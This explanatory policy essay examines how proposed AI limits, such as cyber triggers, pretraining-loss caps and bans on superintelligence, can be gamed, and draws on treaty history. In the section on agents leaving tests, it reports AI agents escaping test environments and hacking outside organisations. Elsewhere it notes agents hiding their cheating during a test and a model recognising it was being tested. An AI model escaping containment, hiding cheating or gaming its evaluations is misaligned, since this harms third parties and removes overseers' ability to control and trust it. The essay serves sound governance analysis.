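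A well-specified trigger only helps if it applies to every developer. OpenAI's framework had a cyber threshold, so GPT-5.5's results led to new safeguards and a programme for trusted users. Anthropic's framework had none, so Mythos Preview triggered no protocol, even though it scored higher on the range. Anthropic did restrict access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, as Epoch AI recounted in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), but that was the company's own decision. Under the proposed common trigger, both models would have needed extra safeguards.

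By December the best models could do far more than solve this range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests on a much harder one, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both models solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The July trigger can still identify a new developer's first dangerous model, but it no longer separates the leading models from one another. Its higher rungs, for finding software flaws and for breaking into well-defended networks, now matter more.

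### Pretraining loss as a common limit

Developers would rather have one number that keeps working as models improve. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before its later training. A tester records the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next in the text, then averages −ln *p* over all the tokens. A lower loss means better prediction. If OpenAI's figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 means it typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%. At a loss of 0.70, the probability is about 50%.

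In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone was a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. He expected "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he did not know which ones. He did not propose that range as the limit, and his plan is for companies rather than states, but a treaty could use the same kind of proxy threshold.

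OpenAI is close to the window. Its best unreleased model had reached a loss of 0.732 in November. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluator METR, found that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before. At that rate the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four.

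Loss has advantages as a limit. It covers broad ability in a single number, it doesn't reach a maximum score the way benchmarks do, and it may give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

The day Pachocki's post appeared, Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that the companies divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one company's software splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other's splits it into 1,600, the first model's loss per token is 0.77 and the second's is 0.63. A rule that loss per token may not fall below 0.70 would stop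 the second model and allow the first.

Comparing Anthropic's and OpenAI's published loss figures directly would be badly misleading. Anthropic's figures range from 0.313 for Claude 1, released in March 2023, to 0.225 for its best internal model. On OpenAI's scale, even Claude 1 would be far past the danger window. The two companies also measured loss on different data, with OpenAI using a fixed sample of its own code.

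Three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, replied that the company had made no specific proposal and that adjusting the units was not hard. They appear to be right about the units, because a tester can use the same text for every model and divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov already used a measure that does not depend on the tokenizer to compare 19 models from several developers. Davidmanheim answered that in a good-faith negotiation other companies should not have to explain why a rule needs adjusting to be fair. Without an adjustment, a developer could also change its loss figure by changing its tokenizer, without changing what the model can do.

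Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool in the company's official answer, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most damaging for a cap on loss alone is that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. 机器之心 gives the figures for four OpenAI models.

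| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. A safety limit needs an upper bound on capabilities. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound", as quoted in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

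OpenAI's models show the same pattern over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025.

Ivanov found that, among models with published weights released between January 2025 and July 2026, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, while the best models' scores rose by 13.3 points a year. About half of the progress (52%, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%) would therefore have continued under a cap. He cautions that the result may not apply to the leading companies' models, especially once a cap pushes all their effort into later training. If that effort succeeds, a cap would slow progress by less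 than half.

**Base-model loss is easy to manipulate.** Benchmark gaming normally means making a model look better than it is, but under a cap on loss, a developer would want the base model to look worse. Kaplan objects, according to 机器之心, that a developer could do this with almost no sacrifice. Customers never use the base model directly, and technical choices in pretraining or in the format of the test data can raise its loss without weakening the finished product. By contrast, a developer that wants to lower the finished model's score on a capability index has to sell a worse product or lie about the result, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie.

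Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give a deliberately silly example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, an essay from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. A model that never writes the letter Z gives every token containing one a probability of zero. Since −ln 0 is infinite, a single Z in the test text makes the model's average loss infinite, even if the model is brilliant at everything else. Any auditor would notice this, but subtler versions probably exist.

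They also point out that gaming may be hard to define here. Developers have legitimate reasons to change tokenizers or to train models to predict several tokens at once, and either change can make the loss figure hard to compare. An auditor would have to judge why the developer made the change. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman calls perplexity very easy to game. Davidmanheim thinks it is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, unless a developer deliberately sabotages its result on a particular data set, a problem a binding limit would have to deal with.

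Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would encourage companies to build smaller base models and apply much more reinforcement learning. He thinks this could be more dangerous, because a reward mistake in one of thousands of training tasks can teach a model to chase scores. 机器之心 reports his evidence, which comes from four Claude models that went through post-training at the same time. Their scores on an automated audit of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell with size, from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

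Kaplan concedes that this evidence is thin. It covers four models from one company, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which could have improved its score. OpenAI's opposite worry also has some support, because as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, so monitors have less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve too, and nobody has settled which risk is larger.

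The two sides are closer than the exchange suggests. Pachocki asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and he listed progress outside pretraining and the difficulty of comparing companies among the problems. Larsen and colleagues conclude that even a simple cap on loss would be worth having. They think it would be harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, and they expect someone to notice the worst abuses and tighten the standard. But they think later training alone might produce an AI researcher better than any human, which could then build still smarter systems while staying under the cap.

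Larsen and colleagues worry more about progress that a company discovers but does not use. A cap on finished models does not stop research into better training methods. A company could obey the cap for a year while developing such methods, then leave the agreement and use them to catch up quickly. A rival could also steal them. The company's test results would not reveal this progress. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit research on pretraining methods, though such research is much harder to measure than a model's loss.

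### Removing an ability

A lower score on a dangerous-capability test does not always mean the developer gamed it. The Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

If a rule had set the line at 85%, Moonshot's change would have moved the model from forbidden to permitted, just as a dishonest test would. But the model really had become worse at hacking, and the purpose of such a rule would be to reduce that ability. A real reduction matters especially for Kimi because Moonshot published its weights in November. Anyone can strip the refusals from a model with public weights, and the developer cannot recall it. Restoring missing knowledge takes more work because it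 requires training the model again.

But Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi's predecessor, which had scored 33%. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the finished model was about as good on three new cyber ranges as Anthropic's Mythos 5, which represented the frontier in June. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Kimi would have passed the imagined rule honestly at 81%, but it would still have been the most capable openly available hacking system that AISI had tested, so the fault would lie with the 85% line.

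A real reduction in ability should also lower scores on tests the developer did not choose. If a model drops ten points on the benchmark named in a rule but does as well as before on unfamiliar tests, its developer has probably removed only the skills that benchmark measures, not the broader ability. An evaluator can also give the model a little extra training and test it again. The faster its score recovers, the more this suggests that the ability was still there. Even if the ability was gone, an attacker with enough time and data could rebuild it.

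### What testers can do about it

*Fixed test conditions* remove most of the developer's room for choice. A rule can specify the budget, the harness, the number of runs and whether safeguards are on, and require the developer to report every run. It can also reverse the burden of proof by requiring the developer to show that the model's true success rate is below some level, rather than relying on whether the model has succeeded in testing. For a level of 5%, the developer would need 59 runs without a success rather than ten, at almost six times the cost. If even one run succeeded, the developer would need a new and larger set.

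But fixed conditions go out of date. The best models solved AISI's new hardest range less than eight months after a model first completed The Last Ones. A treaty that named a particular range would need someone with authority to replace it, and each replacement would reopen the argument about how hard it should be. Developers can also prepare for a test they know in detail. Keeping the tasks secret until the test limits this but makes the result harder for other governments to check.

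*Several measures* make it harder to hide progress that a single measure would miss. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anterola and colleagues similarly track the ability to find software flaws separately from the ability to exploit them, because the two improve at different rates. As with compute and cost, using several measures produces more false alarms. If each of five independent tests wrongly flags a safe model 5% of the time, at least one will flag it 23% of the time.

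*Outside evaluators* can look for evidence that test scores don't show. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the pretraining code and data and to run extra training that might bring out a hidden ability. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to accept embedded evaluators, who would have access much like an employee's and could test models before release. Kaplan also supports a waiting period between training a new model and using it for the company's own AI research, to give evaluators time to finish.

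Such access currently depends on the company's consent. Under a treaty, a government would have to let foreign evaluators examine its companies' unreleased models, including any with military value. Testing would also need enforcement behind it. Anterola and colleagues think outsiders can partly check their cyber trigger today, but that it can't be enforced, because no existing body can compel the necessary audits across companies and punish those that fail. California's SB 53 penalises a developer only for breaking its own framework, so it can't penalise a company for crossing a cyber threshold the company never set.

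## Definitions and exemptions in a prohibition

A rule has to define what it forbids before anyone can count operations or run a test, and a party can sometimes do the forbidden thing under another description. If a term is vague, the party can argue that the rule doesn't apply yet. If the term is very precise, the party can build a near substitute that falls outside it. If the rule exempts research or authorised use, the party can present the same conduct as exempt. Each of these is a *definitional loophole*, a gap between what a rule's words cover and what its drafters wanted to prevent.

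The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, an essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other members of a Forum council, gives three criteria for a good red line. The forbidden behaviour should be well defined and measurable, it should be severely harmful and obviously unacceptable, and the line should apply equally across contexts, countries and times. The essay lists nine possible lines and acknowledges that some do not fully meet these criteria. "Advising on weapons of mass destruction" is hard to define because what counts as effective advice depends on what the user intends and already knows. Defamation law has grey areas and differs between countries, and countries disagree about which groups discrimination law should protect.

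These criteria deal with vagueness but do less about substitutes and exemptions. The rule "No AI system may copy itself to a computer outside its developer's control" is clear and measurable, but it permits any number of unapproved copies inside the developer's own data centre.

### "Superintelligence" in the Sanders bill

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a US bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements, so its definition of superintelligence could end up in a treaty.

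Descriptions of the bill give different thresholds for what it would ban. The statement from Sanders' office in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the text as introduced covers only systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks.

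Imagine a model that equals human experts in 70% of fields and beats them in the other 30%.

| Description of the bill | Performance that triggers the ban | The imagined model |
|---|---|---|
| Office statement in Gizmodo | Surpasses human intelligence | Unclear |
| Sanders and Casar's summary | Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of domains | Forbidden |
| Introduced text, according to Stan | Beats humans in most domains | Permitted |

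The difference matters for existing products. On the day Sanders announced the legislation, OpenAI released Astra, a model that its president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI that roughly equals human ability. A "match or exceed" rule might therefore ban a model already on sale, while a rule about beating humans in most domains would leave its developer ample room to argue that the model isn't covered.

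"Most domains" also requires a list of domains. Suppose a regulator lists ten domains and a model beats people in six of them. If the developer persuades the regulator to divide each of the other four into three, the model beats people in only six of 18. Both lists could be reasonable. The regulator would also have to decide whether "human performance" means that of an average adult, a specialist or the best team in the world.

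The bill has a separate criterion for systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This ability is close to the harm the sponsors want to prevent, but nobody can safely test for it directly, so a developer could keep denying that its system has it.

The sponsors also want to ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Read literally, this list could cover a lot of current AI. Axios reports that OpenAI agents tried to hide their cheating during a test that summer, which looks like a capacity to deceive. If a ban covers many products that nobody intends to withdraw, officials have to choose which ones to pursue, and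 each developer will argue that the ban was not meant to cover its products.

Another Senate bill, S.2938, has a more demanding definition. The summary on the website Congress Docket mentions both long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. If a system must have every listed trait to meet the definition, a developer could avoid it by making its agent stop and restart every few hours, even if the agent resumes its work from saved notes.

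According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the bill would also punish attempts to "circumvent" the ban, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals. That could deter the restarting trick, but a court will hesitate to imprison an engineer for circumventing a definition whose meaning is in dispute. The bill's pause on other advanced systems avoids this problem by using a limit of 10^25 operations, as several treaty drafts do, but this brings all the difficulties of counting compute.

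### Self-replication and "meaningful uplift"

Copying is also hard to define, even though a tester can observe it. The World Economic Forum's red line is that AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves". If a system trains a smaller model on its own outputs, the result is not a copy in the ordinary sense, but it may be able to do most of the same work. If a system opens another session of itself on its developer's servers, a second agent is running, although nobody has copied the model's files. If drafters widened "copy" to include both cases, they would also forbid the common practice of one AI agent starting several others to share a task.

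An exemption for authorised copying could defeat the ban on replication. The Global Call's example forbids replication "without explicit human authorization", so a developer could authorise all future copying with one line in a settings file, and every later copy would comply. The wording from IDAIS, a dialogue among scientists, requires human assistance as well as approval, and assistance is harder to give in advance. A treaty could require a named person to approve each copy, but someone who receives thousands of requests a day will soon approve them without checking.

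Many companies use the phrase "meaningful uplift" for a model's help with weapons. Uplift is the difference between what people can do with the model and without it. Suppose testers use a harmless laboratory exercise as a stand-in. Among novices, 5% succeed with only the internet and 15% succeed when they also have the model. Among experts, the success rate rises from 60% to 62%. A developer could accurately report that the model tripled novices' success rate, that it raised their rate by ten percentage points, or that it raised experts' rate by two. Unless the rule specifies the people, the task and the size of the gain, each side can choose the comparison that suits it.

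A rule could name particular weapons instead, but it would then permit help with any weapon it didn't name. It would probably also need an exemption for vaccine and defence laboratories, which use some of the same knowledge, and somebody would have to decide which laboratories qualify. The Global Call's weapons example prohibits *deploying* systems that facilitate the development of such weapons, so a developer could build such a system and say it had not deployed it.

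### The complaint that the campaign named no lines

Soon after the Global Call appeared, a critic complained in an online discussion that the statement asked for red lines without containing any. The critic thought a red line should be a clear threshold that triggers drastic action, and that the examples in the accompanying FAQ were just ordinary targets for regulation. AI already does some mass surveillance and impersonation, and it has improved steadily on self-replication tests with no obvious place to stop. The critic then invented some deliberately bad lines, such as a ban on AI that communicates inaccurate things, and argued that they had the same form as the campaign's examples. People who signed might later discover they had agreed to very different things.

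One of the organisers replied that including a specific red line in the statement would probably have stopped the project. Even the core team was unsure about the wording, and he thought some versions would have done more harm than good. He wanted governments to negotiate the red lines and a technical body to turn them into tests and update those tests as the science changed. He also saw nothing wrong with arbitrary thresholds, since aviation and nuclear safety use them.

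This is a good defence of a petition, which is meant to start negotiations. But loopholes remain a danger, because the definitions are left to future negotiators, whom the companies and states with most at stake will try hard to influence. The organiser also proposed forbidding the deployment of any AI with a "non-trivial" probability of killing everyone, with a panel of experts deciding the probability. This is worded as a prohibition but is in effect a risk ceiling without a number, which shows how easily the two kinds of limit merge.

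### Japan's research whaling

International courts have had to decide when an exemption is used so broadly that it defeats the rule. The 1946 whaling convention lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". After its members set the limit for commercial whaling at zero from 1986, Japan began a research programme in the Antarctic under such permits and killed about 6,700 minke whales over 18 years. A second programme, JARPA II, followed in 2005, with yearly targets of about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales. Japan sold the meat, which the convention allows.

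Australia sued Japan in 2010, arguing that Japan's research whaling programme was really commercial whaling. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice had to interpret the phrase "for purposes of scientific research". It asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. The court declined to define science and did not try to establish what Japanese officials privately wanted. It accepted that governments can have several motives and that selling meat did not by itself disqualify the programme.

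The judges accepted that JARPA II could broadly count as scientific research, but they found that its design did not fit its aims:

- Japan had roughly doubled the minke target of the first programme without adequately explaining the figure, and had started before the final review of the earlier results.
- It had not seriously studied whether methods that do not kill whales could replace some of the catch.
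- The plan depended on comparing several species, but the fleet took only 18 fin whales in the first seven seasons and no humpbacks.
- The fleet killed about 3,600 minke whales in eight seasons, far below target. Japan replied that the smaller samples were still useful, which suggested to the court that the target had been too high.
- Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers from the programme, which used data from nine whales and did not address its main objectives.

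By 12 votes to 4, the court ruled that the permits fell outside the exemption and ordered Japan to revoke them.

This method works well for detecting gaming because it doesn't depend on a confession. Anyone can compare a plan, a sample size and a list of publications with the stated aim. But the judgment came nine years after the programme began, and four judges who saw the same evidence disagreed.

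A party can also redesign its programme to pass the test. Japan stopped its Antarctic hunt for one season and returned in 2015 with a new research plan to catch 333 minke whales a year. That was well below the old target, but more than the fleet had caught in any of the last four seasons of JARPA II, when protest ships disrupted the hunt. Japan also withdrew its consent to the court's jurisdiction over disputes about research on marine life. In 2019 it left the convention and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

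### A ban on chemicals that were not on the list

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines what it prohibits partly by purpose. Chemical weapons include any toxic chemical, and the ingredients for making one, unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. Phosgene was a poison gas in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics, so a plastics factory may hold tonnes of it, but an army may not put it in shells.

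The convention also has three lists of chemicals, which mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check. The lists do not define chemical weapons, so a state can't make a legal weapon by inventing an unlisted poison.

In March 2018, somebody poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed late in the Cold War. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. The agent was on none of the convention's lists, but using it as a weapon was already illegal because of its purpose. Its absence from the lists mattered more for detection. Six months earlier, the convention's inspectors had confirmed that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had *declared*.

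The member states added Novichok agents to the strictest list in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020. After the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned that August, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs the inspections, found a nerve agent that resembled the newly listed ones but was not on the list. A ban based only on the list would have missed it even after the amendment, but the purpose test covered it without any change to the text.

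Purpose-based wording has weak points too. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hostages, and more than 120 hostages died, most of them from the gas. Russia could call this law enforcement, which is a permitted purpose under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention's member states did not decide until 2021, by a divided vote, that spraying such chemicals is inconsistent with law enforcement.

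### AI agents that left the test

CNPD's *The AI Act in Action* (2026), a presentation by Luxembourg's data protection authority, describes two research exemptions in the EU's AI Act. One covers AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service.

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent and an Anthropic model got out of their test environments and hacked other organisations. The OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and the Anthropic model gained access to three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the European Commission's AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 6 December, *EU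 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

A lawyer and a European Commission official disagree about whether the EU AI Act applies when a model escapes during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it a stretch to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. The official, who was not named, said that the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

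The Commission also told the reporter Joana Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies from the start of a model's large pretraining run until its retirement. But *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also quotes Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, who sees no clear consensus on models still in testing, because the Act is built around placing products on the market.

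The two official positions lead to different results if two laboratories run the same test with the same weak containment and an agent escapes from only one of them. If the duties begin with pretraining, as the broad position holds, the Commission can act against both laboratories. If it has to wait for an effect on the market, it cannot act against the one whose agent did not escape. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which is closer to the broad position.

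The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article about medical AI, points out that the Act never defines these conditions in general terms. An escaped agent is certainly in the real world, but its developer can say it never meant to test the agent there.

None of this shows that OpenAI or Anthropic gamed the rules. They were running tests, and they disclosed the escapes. But a company could game the rules by prolonging what it calls testing. It could keep its strongest model off the market for months, have its own staff use it every day, and describe all of that as development. On one reading of the Act, internal use already counts as putting a model into service unless it serves only scientific research. If regulators adopt that reading, calling the work "testing" will protect a developer much less.

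The whaling court's method could help with a disguised research programme. A regulator could ask what the company wanted to learn, how many agents and how much internet access that required, and what it did with the results. The method is less useful for the summer's accidents, which involved carelessness rather than a false purpose. For those, Gori suggests asking what the provider did to prevent the escape.

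### What purpose-based wording costs

A purpose test means drafters do not have to predict every substitute, and the Navalny case is strong evidence for it. But each verdict then depends on judgement, and judges can disagree, as they did over JARPA II. In a treaty between rivals, each government will tend to believe its own laboratories' explanations and doubt the other side's. An international body also needs the power to rule on the dispute, and a state that expects to lose can withhold its consent, as Japan later did.

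Purpose is probably harder to judge for AI than for chemicals. Inspectors can compare a factory's stock of a toxic chemical with the amount it needs, because production uses the chemical up. A model is not used up, and the same files can serve a vaccine laboratory or a weapons programme. Regulators would have to look at other evidence, such as which abilities the developer trained deliberately, who has access, which safeguards the developer removed, and whether the claimed research produces findings.

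Drafters can reduce the judgement a prohibition requires by combining a list with a general clause, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. A rule on self-replication might list forbidden acts, such as unapproved copying to outside computers, and also ban any other arrangement that leaves a system running after its operator has ordered it to stop. The list would settle familiar cases quickly, and the general clause would cover smaller successor models and extra sessions without naming them. Because the clause refers to an effect rather than a motive, an inspector could check part of it by ordering a shutdown and looking for anything still running.

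## Small steps, shifting baselines and revised lines

A clear definition does not help much if a party goes past it gradually and nobody thinks any single step is worth a fight. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling gives the example of a child told to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in. When nobody objects he stands up, since no more of him is wet than before. Then he wades about at the same depth, then a little deeper, and soon his parents are only asking him not to swim too far. A party using these *salami tactics* advances by steps that are each too small to provoke a response, until the total is more than anyone would have allowed at once.

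### Why small steps go unanswered

*Salami Tactics* (2021), a study of how states expand without starting a major war, models how a rival responds to a *fait accompli*, in which a state changes the situation without asking. The rival either accepts the change or retaliates. It accepts if the harm from retaliating would outweigh the present and future influence it expects to save.

An invented example shows how much the case for responding depends on expected future steps. Suppose a state plans 20 steps that each do its rival 1 unit of harm, and any response does the rival 5 units of harm. A rival that weighs each step by itself never responds, because it would lose 5 units to save 1, and it ends up losing 20. Now suppose the rival foresees all 20 steps and thinks a response has an even chance of undoing the latest step and preventing the rest. Responding to the first step saves 10 units on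 average, well above the 5 lost by responding. By the twelfth step, only 9 units are still at stake, so a response saves 4.5 on average and is no longer worthwhile. A rival that waits until it is sure of the pattern may therefore wait past the point where responding would leave it better off.

These calculations assume that every step does the same harm. Under an AI limit, the later steps would probably do the most harm because they would bring the most capable systems. A response should therefore stay worthwhile for longer.

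The study finds that salami tactics appeal most to a state when its rival would lose a lot by retaliating, the step is hard to reverse and requires few resources, the rival does not much fear further steps, and the state expects more gains to follow. AI releases can meet all of these conditions. Withdrawing a product that millions of people use is expensive, and nobody can recall published weights. The developer would have paid for the upgrade anyway, each upgrade looks routine, and the next one is only months away.

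Some lines are easier to advance on than others. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, argues that a red line with any of four weaknesses is especially vulnerable. He developed the theory further in *Advancing Without Attacking* (2018). The four weaknesses apply readily to AI:

- An *arbitrary* line does not follow any natural boundary, so a step beyond it looks much like the step before. Nothing special happens to a model at 10^25 FLOP.
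- An *imprecise* line leaves people unsure where it runs, as "meaningful uplift" does.
- An *incomplete* line blocks one route and leaves another open. A limit on training that ignores computation at the time of use is an example.
- An *unverifiable* line is one that a party can cross without anyone being able to tell.

Making a red line more precise can also make it more arbitrary and less complete. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, one participant said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk that worries people. "No autonomous self-improvement" is imprecise, because ordinary programming tools already help to improve AI systems a little. A rule that forbids an AI system from writing more than half of its successor's code is precise, but the 50% threshold is arbitrary and the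 rule doesn't cover the choice of experiments.

Altman found that two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 targeted a grey area, such as an ambiguous border or an island between two countries. In related work cited in *Salami Tactics*, he found that states gained territory about nine times as often by fait accompli as by threats.

This supports the point about grey areas better than it supports the idea of salami tactics. Altman's records since 1918 contain only a few cases where one state repeatedly took small pieces of land from another, among them Germany's expansion in the 1930s and the disputes over the Spratly Islands. Most land grabs were single events. But AI developers release new models every few months, so they can repeat small steps far more easily than armies can.

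Schelling also warned that salami tactics "do not always work". The Soviet Union built up its position in Cuba for a long time before the crisis of 1962, apparently without realising that American patience had limits. Schelling thought a country could discourage small steps by gaining a reputation for sometimes reacting when it did not have to.

### Iran's enrichment, step by step

Iran's nuclear programme advanced after 2019 in small steps that were unusually well measured. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% (the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) and to keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride. Weapons-grade uranium is usually about 90%. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors were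 still finding that Iran kept to the limits. Iran began to abandon the limits a year later.

| Date | What IAEA inspectors confirmed |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2019 | Stockpile above 300 kg |
| 8 July 2019 | Enrichment above 3.67%, to about 4.5% |
| November 2019 | Enrichment at Fordow, an underground site where the deal barred it |
| 4 January 2021 | Enrichment to 20% |
| 17 April 2021 | Enrichment to 60% |

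Iran presented these steps as a response to the American withdrawal. It relied on provisions of the deal that let a party reduce its commitments when another party fails to meet its own, and it said it would reverse the steps if it got the promised sanctions relief. The move to 60% came days after an explosion at its Natanz enrichment plant, which Iran blamed on Israel. Because Iran announced the steps, they were not gaming in the strict sense, but they show that a limit can be exceeded step by step even when outsiders can check it.

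The 3.67% limit was precise, and inspectors could verify it at the sites they visited, but it was arbitrary. Few governments would risk a war over the difference between 3.67% and 4.5%. The percentages also made the early steps look smaller than they were, because uranium enriched to 20% has already had about nine-tenths of the separation work needed to reach weapons grade, and uranium at 60% has had about 99%. Iran stopped at 60%, below the figure that most people associate with a bomb.

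Analysts disagreed about what the steps meant, and the measurements fit both of their interpretations. A commentary from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, written while Hassan Rouhani was Iran's president, described the steps mainly as political signalling. It noted that Rouhani had not threatened to reduce inspectors' access, and that the IAEA could spot and report a dash for a bomb within days. It called a secret programme at hidden sites more likely than such a dash. *Blocking the Breakout* (Noronha, 2024), a paper for the hawkish institute JINSA, instead described a programme creeping towards a weapon. It cited a July 2024 US intelligence report that Iran's activities had left the country better placed to build a nuclear device if it chose to.

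Responding to Iran's steps took much longer than detecting them. The United States had already imposed most of its economic penalties before the first step, so it had few left that were easy to impose. Britain, France and Germany opened the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020, which changed little. Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, six years after the first step and more than four years after Iran began enriching uranium to 60%. By then Iran had over 400 kg of 60% enriched uranium. The attacks also made detection harder, because Iran then blocked the IAEA from the bombed sites.

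### Ten per cent more than what is already available

Small steps can also defeat a risk ceiling if the ceiling applies to *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds over a chosen baseline, usually the tools already available. There is a good argument for measuring risk this way, since withholding a model protects almost nobody if people can already get the same dangerous help from a free one.

A limit on the risk each release adds does not cap total risk if the baseline rises with every release. Suppose a rule lets each release add up to 10% to the risk from tools already available. The first release can raise the risk to 1.1 times its original level. The new model then counts as an available tool, so the second release can raise the risk to 1.1 × 1.1, or 1.21 times the original level. After *n* releases, the risk can reach 1.1^*n* times the original level.

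| Number of releases | Risk if each adds 10% to the latest baseline | Risk if each adds 10% of the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 25 | 10.8 | 3.5 |

Every one of these releases passes, and every company can truthfully report its 10%. If five companies each release two models a year, the twenty-fifth release comes after two and a half years. This can happen without anyone planning it, as long as each company counts its rivals' latest models as part of the baseline. The table is not a forecast, because many releases add nothing to a particular risk and better defences can lower the total. But a regulator who sees only the separate 10% figures cannot tell whether the total is rising.

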